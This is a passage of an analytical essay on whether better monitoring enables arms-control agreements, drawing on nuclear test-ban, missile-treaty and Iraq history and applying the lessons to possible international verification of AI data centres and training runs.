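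A hypothetical example shows how the monitoring needed to enforce a deal can also make one impossible. Suppose peace is worth 100 in total and the inspected state's walk-away value is 45. The watching state's is 40 when it has only satellites, which catch cheating 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that compliance requires a detection probability of 60 percent, and that every ten points of extra detection reveal enough to raise the watching state's walk-away value by 5. At 60 percent that value is 55, so the two values add up to exactly 100 and a deal is just possible. If every ten points add 8 instead, the total is 109, and no division of 100 satisfies both states. The inspected state could then safely accept a detection probability of only about 49 percent, which is too low to reassure its rival.

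Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. The model leaves no room for deadlock because both states know each other's payoffs, so they agree about what a race would bring and can share what they save by avoiding it. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But two governments that each expect to win the race may have no terms that both prefer, even if inspections revealed only compliance.

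### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States was never convinced of this and invaded in 2003. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors to protect himself rather than to hide weapons. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether giving in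 to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and demanded more access, which made the inspections even more threatening to Saddam. The documents support this part of the story well. The claim that a deal would have prevented the war is weaker, since it assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons.

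Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, so only inspectors could have checked the limits. Allied inspectors had done this successfully in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain had also promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little help it could give.

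This account fits awkwardly with the finding by Downs and colleagues that American officials missed most of Japan's violations of the same naval limits. Coe and Vaynman concede that spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage. But their theory is about what governments believed when they signed, and the British and American papers they cite show that officials were confident nobody could hide a battleship.

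Their Cold War evidence includes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles small enough to move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into American factories.

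In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 were hard to tell apart because they had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so the better-designed inspections don't fully explain the agreement.

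Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### When a better sensor is mainly a better spy

New technology can ease the trade-off or make it worse. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the effect depends largely on whether a state needs its rival's permission to use a new tool. A satellite can photograph a missile base with or without a treaty, so using the picture to check a treaty does the other side no extra harm. Vaynman therefore expects cheap small satellites to make agreements more likely.

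Monitoring tools that need the host's permission are riskier for the host, which has to know what they collect, a condition Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The host can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or remembering. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution offers more control. A drone offers less because it can change its path, and its owner would have to disclose how it works to prove that it won't. A new sensor is therefore likely to help spying more than monitoring if it needs the host's cooperation, collects more than the agreement requires, and gives the host no way to check what it collected.

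Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall, although it should make those without inspections easier by helping states search images from their own satellites. Inspections become riskier for the state that hosts them. A host used to know roughly what it had to hide, but if its rival can use AI to combine many scraps of data, the host can no longer tell which scraps are dangerous to reveal. The rival can't reassure the host by revealing its algorithms, since it may also use them for other military purposes, and even their designers can't fully explain them. AI can also help a state cheat by producing fake satellite images or decoys that fool the other side's software.

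### Where AI data centres fall

The trade-off is also harsher for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might learn.

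To test the idea, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in the modern era, 24 in all. Some changed position over time, so there were 29 cases. They then used the texts of arms agreements since 1816, histories of failed talks and government archives to see which agreements states reached and what the obstacles were.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
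| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, relying on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often on a narrow range of activities; nuclear inspections were intrusive. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

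The only agreement in the bottom right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, is the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider it flawed because of its verification problems. Five cases is a small number, and the two researchers classified the cases themselves. Their best evidence compares two negotiations between the same countries. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. In the same period their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The same leaders could agree about missiles in silos but not about spacecraft, so political hostility alone doesn't explain the failure.

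Their findings also complicate Coe and Vaynman's account, which credits better satellites for the success of the missile talks of the early 1970s after an attempt at a freeze failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but analysts couldn't tell military rockets from space launchers. By 1971 they could, mainly because the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos while its space rockets grew larger. If that is right, Soviet missiles and rockets had changed more than American monitoring had.

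Vaynman and Volpe put military AI systems in the dead zone. The signs of a system's purpose lie deep in its code, and a government that let a rival examine the code might expose the workings of many other systems. This conclusion doesn't extend to data centres, which the 29 cases don't cover because the study left out components such as microprocessors. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, is sceptical of any arms control limits on AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that the methods used to count and cap weapons don't suit it.

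A data centre scores high on the distinguishability scale if the question is whether it exists, because it is large and uses a great deal of power, but low if the question is what its chips are doing, which outsiders cannot see. Integration is high, since one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cap on the number of large data centres would therefore resemble the old limits on warships, while a cap on what the chips do, such as a limit on training runs or on AI that improves AI, would fall in or near the dead zone.

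This position can change, as it did with missiles. Governments accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants partly because the plants were separate from other facilities. If companies trained their most capable models at dedicated sites and did their military and customer work elsewhere, inspectors at the training sites would see less unrelated work. The companies would lose some flexibility and would still have to protect their training methods.

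### When somebody publishes the findings

Monitoring from outside avoids the transparency-security trade-off, but its results can still do harm if they become public. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways this can happen. In what it calls the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that many others are breaking a rule and may conclude that breaking it carries little disgrace. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a particular rival is cheating and breaks the rule too in self-defence.

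In one model, an enforcer discovers a violation that a third country doesn't know about. If the enforcer can force the violator to stop, it publishes the evidence, and the third country has no need to react. It also publishes if the third country would comply anyway. But if the violator won't stop and publicity would lead the third country to cheat as well, the enforcer keeps quiet.

To test this, Carnegie and Carson looked at states that secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the international ban on their spread took shape in the late 1960s. At the time, international inspectors mostly visited only facilities that governments had declared, so the United States often knew much more than anyone else. In declassified American documents, Carnegie and Carson found that leaders concealed what they knew when they thought a programme was irreversible and that other countries would respond by starting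 their own. Otherwise, leaders shared the information to reassure other states and organize punishment.

The documents are good evidence that officials feared publicity. It is harder to know whether publicity would have spread nuclear weapons, because officials withheld the information in the cases that worried them most. Secrecy also had a drawback, since countries trust the rules less if they suspect that the enforcer hides violations. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organization with less freedom to choose what it reveals might sometimes do better.

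Aoyagi and colleagues found that people cooperated more when both players saw the same signals, which seems to suggest that sharing monitoring results helps cooperation. But no third parties were watching in that experiment, and they are the source of the harm that Carnegie and Carson describe. An AI agreement among several developers would have third parties. With so few members, a single published breach would also mean that a large share of them had broken the agreement.

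### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Inspectors in a data centre might also learn how capable a rival is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which that knowledge is dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

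Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the risk rises to five in twelve, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

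More information sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1.5, the risk is still zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, and about 33 percent when each team knows only its own. Making both capabilities public lowers it to about 30 percent. When teams care less about losing, the runner-up has less reason to gamble, and a leader who can see that it is well ahead can be more careful. In this model, better information about rivals is most dangerous between bitter enemies with similar capabilities.

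The model suggests that measuring rivals' capabilities without limiting them could make a race worse. It does not show that verifying restraint is dangerous, because its teams have no agreement to keep and cannot observe or promise safety. Frontier developers also publish a great deal about what their AI models can do, so they can no longer be completely ignorant of one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

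### A loop that feeds itself

Mark Daley, a computer scientist and university AI officer, argues that these problems make one another worse. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. The agreement would warn each side of what the other was doing without limiting the runs.

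Suppose China fears that American analysts will learn more from its records than whether it has complied, so it hands over less. The incomplete records leave doubt about compliance. American opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once did. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases China's fear of spying. The same thing can happen with the roles reversed.

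Better AI analysis can find more violations in a given set of records, but it can also extract more secrets from them. Even simple reports of chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. A government must also consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in records the rival has kept. So the side being monitored plans for the worst and restricts access further, even though the tools for checking its compliance have improved.

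Each step in the loop has precedents, but Daley gives no example of the whole loop happening, and it need not end in failure. In the INF talks, the United States dropped its demand for unlimited access once it realized that the access would apply to American factories too, and both sides settled for less. Daley also assumes that both governments want the warning, so the loop would never start in a deadlock.

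### Monitoring that reveals little else

The obvious response is to build tools that reveal compliance and almost nothing else. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Such tools would need what Daley calls filterability, which means that the inspected side can check what the system collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on.

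The INF sensor shows that two hostile nuclear powers can accept a device of this sort, though it only classified missiles leaving one factory. For nuclear warheads, Vaynman describes research on barriers that strip sensitive details out of a measurement, and on zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects match without revealing their design. In AI, Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but adds that this does not show that a whole inspection system would withstand a hostile government. The fully verifiable data centre that IFP wants the United States to build would be a bigger trial.

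A neutral inspectorate could instead report only whether each side had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a government might not.

Even a perfect filter would cover only the sites where it was installed, so proof that a declared data centre stayed below a threshold would not rule out an undeclared one elsewhere. Finding hidden sites is a job for satellites and intelligence agencies, and IFP recommends that US agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. The agencies would not need China's permission, but China could not check what they collected.

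Negotiators could also settle for less proof. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that past arms agreements only partly matched stricter verification to more dangerous weapons. For AI, it considers many unintrusive checks more feasible than very intrusive inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal never needs perfect monitoring. The Americans signed the INF Treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much. If one hidden training run could decide the AI race, the parties would need far more certainty, and a filter would have to let more information through.

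## Did better monitoring bring about nuclear arms control?

Amodo and AI Frontiers both appeal to nuclear history, but Amodo puts the technology first and AI Frontiers puts the political decision first. Nuclear testing is a good case for comparing the two accounts because the ability to detect hidden tests improved for about four decades, while governments' interest in banning tests rose and fell several times. If better monitoring brought about agreements, the timing of the treaties should roughly match improvements in seismology.

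### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four Western and four communist, met in Geneva to study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They concluded that about 170 land stations, ten ships and inspections of suspicious sites could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed talks on a ban. The talks opened in October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for almost three years.

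Technical advice led to negotiations more directly in this case than anywhere else in this history. But fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people in many countries, and the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests that March. The scientists met because their governments were already considering a ban.

More research then made a ban look harder to check. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than scientists had expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. In 1959 American physicists raised the problem of cavity decoupling, in which a tester muffles an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber. An experiment in a Mississippi salt dome later confirmed the effect. Daley points out that the importance of decoupling depended on guesses about how easily a country could dig such a chamber and hide the work. Opponents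 of a ban chose the guesses that most favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and the consequences of being caught.

The United States responded with Project Vela, a research programme that supplied standard instruments to more than a hundred seismic stations around the world, set off explosions to study their signals, and developed satellites to watch for tests in space. The research narrowed the dispute. By 1962 it suggested that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than American scientists had feared. The United States, which had once asked for twenty inspections a year, reduced its demand to seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

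Daley notes that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. If seventy earthquakes a year had remained ambiguous and inspectors had picked among them at random, three inspections would have caught a single hidden test about 4 percent of the time, and seven would have caught it 10 percent of the time. A government that thought one hidden test was dangerous would not be reassured by either rate, though one that worried only about a long series of tests might accept either.

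The two governments also disagreed about what inspections were for. According to Krass (1985), writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without checks, while the Soviets regarded checks without disarmament as spying.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following summer their negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in about ten days in Moscow to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. The first Vela satellites, built to detect tests in space, were not launched until a week after the treaty took effect. Monitoring capability helps explain which tests the treaty covered, but the crisis better explains its timing.

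The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout from testing, but tests continued underground, and each superpower carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. American military leaders had supported the treaty on the condition that the United States keep up a vigorous underground testing programme.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), verification had little to do with the choice of that number. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The cap took effect only in 1976,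 and in the meantime the United States tested warheads two to seven times larger than the limit.

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion by averaging the height of its waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then converting the magnitude to kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known size. The American formula relied largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the formula overestimated explosions there. The United States had already seen how large this error could be in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

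In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This made legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. According to van der Vink and Paine, with the best estimate of the correction, every Soviet test fell within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

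Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. American estimates were supposed to be accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one-in-forty chance of being measured at 150 or below. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both appear legal about once in 1,600 tries.

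American seismologists could have made better estimates by combining several independent measurements of the same explosion. This shrinks the uncertainty factor from K to K^(1/√Z), where Z is the number of methods. Two methods reduce a factor of 2 to about 1.6, and three reduce it to about 1.5. With stations inside the Soviet Union, they could have used three kinds of wave instead of one.

President Ronald Reagan asked instead for CORRTEX, which estimates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres away. It works only if the tester helps set it up, so it cannot detect secret tests. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be at most slightly better than well-calibrated seismic readings.

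In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In Nevada, American scientists using the CORRTEX system measured their own country's bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the yield the Americans had planned. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, credit the joint experiments with changing both sides' views of what their instruments could do. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the American accusation that the Soviets had cheated, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, though by then the Cold War was also ending.

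The strongest evidence that verification was not the main obstacle is what Washington turned down. In 1979, the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, but withdrew the proposal after the Soviets accepted, citing limits on technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. In 1988, a Pentagon official who had just left office wrote that colleagues who hoped to slow progress towards a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages.

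Supporters of a full ban also acted for political reasons. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the threshold treaty from the Senate because he feared that opponents would use the ratification debate to attach conditions ruling out a full ban.

Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a test ban, so his account of American motives is not neutral. The Office of Technology Assessment had less of a stake and reached much the same technical conclusion. Both countries said they were observing the limit throughout the 14 years when the treaty was unratified.

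### What counted as adequate

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates. They reasoned that monitors would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that a single undetected test would bring little military benefit. Reagan's officials called the treaty unverifiable because of the same uncertainty. Seismologists had improved their methods in the meantime, so the judgement changed because Reagan's officials applied a stricter standard.

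The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied how governments set that standard. In the 1960s, strategists such as Thomas Schelling called verification "adequate" if it could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. How large a violation must be to count as significant depends on what one believes about the rival. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher writes that Reagan's officials believed the danger came from untrustworthy Soviet leaders rather than from the weapons themselves. To someone who believes that, even a small gap in monitoring looks dangerous. Gallagher also warns supporters of arms control against treating such disputes as purely technical, because opponents can then hide political motives behind technical claims that nobody can disprove.

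*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) follows test-ban politics from 1945 into the Reagan years. It finds that governments agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want the accord and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. They fail to agree partly because the superpowers' adversarial style of checking adds to the temptation to cheat or spy, and partly because players who don't want arms control deliberately make these difficulties worse.

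The study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority even with satisfactory verification. The government had said for years that verification was the problem, so the announcement was an admission of deadlock. Governments rarely distinguish so openly between whether they can verify a ban and whether they want one.

### A network that came after the testing stopped

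The major testing moratoriums began before governments had agreed on a comprehensive ban or anyone had built the network to monitor one. In 1989 two Soviet tests accidentally released radioactive material, setting off a protest movement in Kazakhstan. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later, France followed in April 1992, and in September the US Congress imposed one that President George H. W. Bush had tried to prevent.

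From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both blocs, met in Geneva to prepare for a test-ban treaty by designing a worldwide system for sharing seismic data, which it tested in international exercises. When negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in 1994, much of the design already existed, and the treaty was ready for signature in 1996. The Group's work probably shortened the negotiations considerably, but in the previous 18 years it had not caused them to start.

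The United States signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Critics objected that small tests might escape detection, but many of their arguments had nothing to do with monitoring. Spring's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation days before the vote, stressed that the treaty would permanently bar the United States from testing and warned that over-ambitious arms control often backfires. Opponents also argued that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons required a strong American deterrent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

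The monitoring network has since performed well. It detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which released less than a kiloton of energy and took place before many of the planned stations were working. North Korea had never signed the treaty, and detection did not stop it from testing. Corden describes the foreign reaction to the third test, in 2013, as overwhelmingly negative, but three more tests followed. The US Senate did not return to the treaty in the two decades after its vote, though the United States kept to its own moratorium. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

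### What satellites could count

Monitoring had more influence on the missile agreements of 1972. The United States had photographed Soviet territory from orbit since 1960, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited objects large enough to show up in the pictures. The interim agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, but did not count missiles or warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted interceptor launchers, the areas where each side could put them, and the placement of large radars. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the diplomatic name for satellites and other remote monitoring. The United States did not publicly admit to having these satellites until 1978.

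Anything satellites couldn't count was much harder to limit. A silo reveals little about how many warheads its missile carries, and both countries went on fitting missiles with several warheads while the launcher freeze was in force. The SALT II treaty of 1979 addressed this with a counting rule. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number tested. The rule made flight tests more revealing, and the Soviet Union violated the agreement by encrypting test data, as Egel and Vaynman recount.

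The wish for a deal had sources other than better monitoring. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that an arms race in missile defences would impose "colossal costs" on both sides without making either much safer. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration later pursued several aims through the ABM Treaty, including military advantage.

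The Soviet Union was refusing inspections, so without satellites the two governments would have had to take each other's word about missile silos. SALT is therefore the best evidence in nuclear history that monitoring made a particular agreement possible. But satellites had been flying for almost 12 years before SALT was signed, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that Soviet missiles had also become easier to recognize by then.

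### Satellites without treaties

Satellites may also restrain states that have signed no agreement. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest if both did. They wrote in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the result held after they allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

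They think the cause is the loss of surprise. A satellite, unlike an ordinary spy, still works when the other side knows about it. A would-be attacker that knows its victim can see troops gathering has less reason to attack, and the victim has less reason to strike first out of fear.

The finding is about war rather than arms, and the states that could build satellites were few and unusual. In several of the pairs where both states had satellites, both also had nuclear weapons, which gave them another reason to avoid war. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

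Early and Gartzke applied their argument to the Russian troops massing near Ukraine in early 2022. On the political science site Good Authority, they wrote that satellites had deprived Moscow of surprise and that the size of the invasion now required might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also cautioned that satellite images could not reveal his motives and that exposure does not always prevent aggression. Russia invaded that February even though satellites had exposed its buildup. One war doesn't overturn a pattern across 60 years, but this one fits the theory in the earlier sections that monitoring cannot deter a government that would rather fight than hold back.

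### What happened after cheating

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 even though it contained no inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little new of it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and admitted to the programme only in 1992. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The lack of verification did not prevent agreement, but it made cheating less risky. A later attempt to add inspections failed, partly over commercial secrets and export controls, according to Daley.

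In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The satellite evidence had been good throughout those six years, but the Soviet leadership had changed. Egel and Vaynman add that the Americans signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the violation was unresolved, so known cheating didn't prevent a new agreement.

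In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied the charge and later deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Perkovich thinks Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfair after the military balance shifted, which would have given it a reason to cheat or leave. American intelligence caught this violation, as it had caught the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the Russian government, unlike the Soviet government in the radar case, did not want better relations.

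Good monitoring has also failed to protect agreements that nobody was breaking. Perkovich points out that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States withdrew in 2002, and that Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear agreement when President Donald Trump abandoned it. International inspectors were visiting Iranian sites at the time, but the United States had decided that it no longer wanted the terms.

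New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, comes close to the experiment described in the fourth test. After it took effect in 2011, the two countries' inspectors made more than 300 visits to each other's bases and could check how many warheads individual missiles carried, which satellites could not. The two governments suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Although the inspections had not failed, Russia then refused to resume them as relations collapsed over Ukraine, and in 2023 it formally suspended its participation in the treaty.

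Restraint continued for a while after inspections stopped in 2020. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ran out. Asked about the treaty in January 2026, Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute. It expired the following month. Trump said he wanted a better agreement with more countries, so he may have been holding out for other terms rather than rejecting limits altogether. Either way, the two governments had a proven method of counting each other's warheads, though they had not used it since 2020.

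### Uncertainty as an opening

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, offers an explanation other than monitoring for when governments reach agreements. Vaynman proposes that the cause is often domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest. Upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure of what it is facing. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can help the two sides reach an agreement, although political scientists usually regard it as dangerous.

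Vaynman describes two paths to an arms control agreement. In the first, states that had relied on an informal understanding become less confident in each other and hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. In the second, states that had expected their rival to cheat become less sure that it would, and risk an agreement with intrusive inspections. Neither path requires trust or any actual change in the rival.

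Invented numbers illustrate how monitoring affects a government's willingness to sign a deal. Suppose the government values mutual restraint at 6, an open race at 2, and holding back while its rival secretly cheats at −10. Inspections reduce the value of a deal by 1 and catch cheating in time 90 percent of the time, which leads back to an open race. Without inspections, the government would sign only if it were more than 75 percent sure that its rival would comply. Inspections lower that threshold to about 42 percent. A government that is 10 percent sure would therefore race either way, and one that is 50 percent sure would sign only with inspections. Above about 91 percent, it would prefer a deal without inspections.

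In this example, political change moves the government's estimate, and monitoring determines how far the estimate must move before the government will agree. If the estimate stayed at 10 percent, the government would refuse even inspections that caught all cheating, because their drawbacks would still outweigh the small chance of success.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main case. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The Soviet leaders had doubts too, and late in 1986 Gorbachev's senior advisers were studying how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in that year's elections would affect American policy. Vaynman writes that the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

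The book grew out of a dissertation of the same name, in which Vaynman (2014) found statistical support for the idea in agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes, and the type of monitoring depended on how hostile the states had been to each other before.

But upheaval cannot be the whole explanation. Governments change constantly, yet Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The US presidency changed parties in January 2025, and New START still lapsed a year later. Perkovich sees domestic politics as the main obstacle, because American politicians who compromise with an adversary now face heavy political damage at home. The two views are compatible if upheaval matters most when it raises doubts about a rival's hostility and leaves leaders free to act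 on those doubts.

### The four tests

The first test is whether monitoring improved before each agreement, and the record is mixed. Photographic satellites preceded SALT by almost 12 years, but satellites for detecting nuclear tests in space arrived just after the 1963 test ban, and most of the global test-monitoring network came after the 1996 test ban. If governments had been waiting for better monitoring, it should have arrived shortly before each agreement.

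The second test is whether behaviour changed or only the reporting did. The INF Treaty passes easily, because both sides destroyed an entire class of missiles under inspection. The 1963 treaty cleared the air of fallout but moved testing underground, and SALT shifted competition from launchers to warheads. By contrast, the supposed Soviet violations of the threshold treaty came largely from a bad correction factor, so a change in the reports was little evidence of how the Soviets had behaved.

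Nearly every agreement came after some other large change. The missile crisis happened shortly before the 1963 treaty, Gorbachev came to power before the INF Treaty, and the Cold War ended before the comprehensive test ban. Rival explanations of this kind are weakest for SALT, which is also where monitoring contributed most.

The fourth test, which covers periods when monitoring stayed good but politics worsened, gives the clearest evidence against crediting verification for arms control. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran agreement while the other party was complying, and Russia shut out the New START inspectors. Simmons and Hopkins would expect some restraint to survive such a period, and some did. Russia kept saying it observed the New START limits for three years without inspections. That restraint owed more to commitment, or to a lack of interest in building more warheads,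 than to anyone's ability to check.

These cases are few and not independent, since most involve the same two countries, but they favour AI Frontiers' account of what came first. Better monitoring seldom made a government want nuclear limits, and governments that didn't want them could always find fault with the monitoring. Monitoring did, however, determine much of what the treaties covered, and in 1972 and 1987 it let governments that already wanted a deal sign one they would probably have refused without it.

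## Did tracking fishing vessels make fleets and states cooperate?

Fishing offers many more cases than nuclear arms control. It involves thousands of ships and dozens of governments, and in about half a century the means of checking on them went from captains' own reports to satellite radar. The underlying problem is similar, since a rival can catch any fish that one crew leaves.

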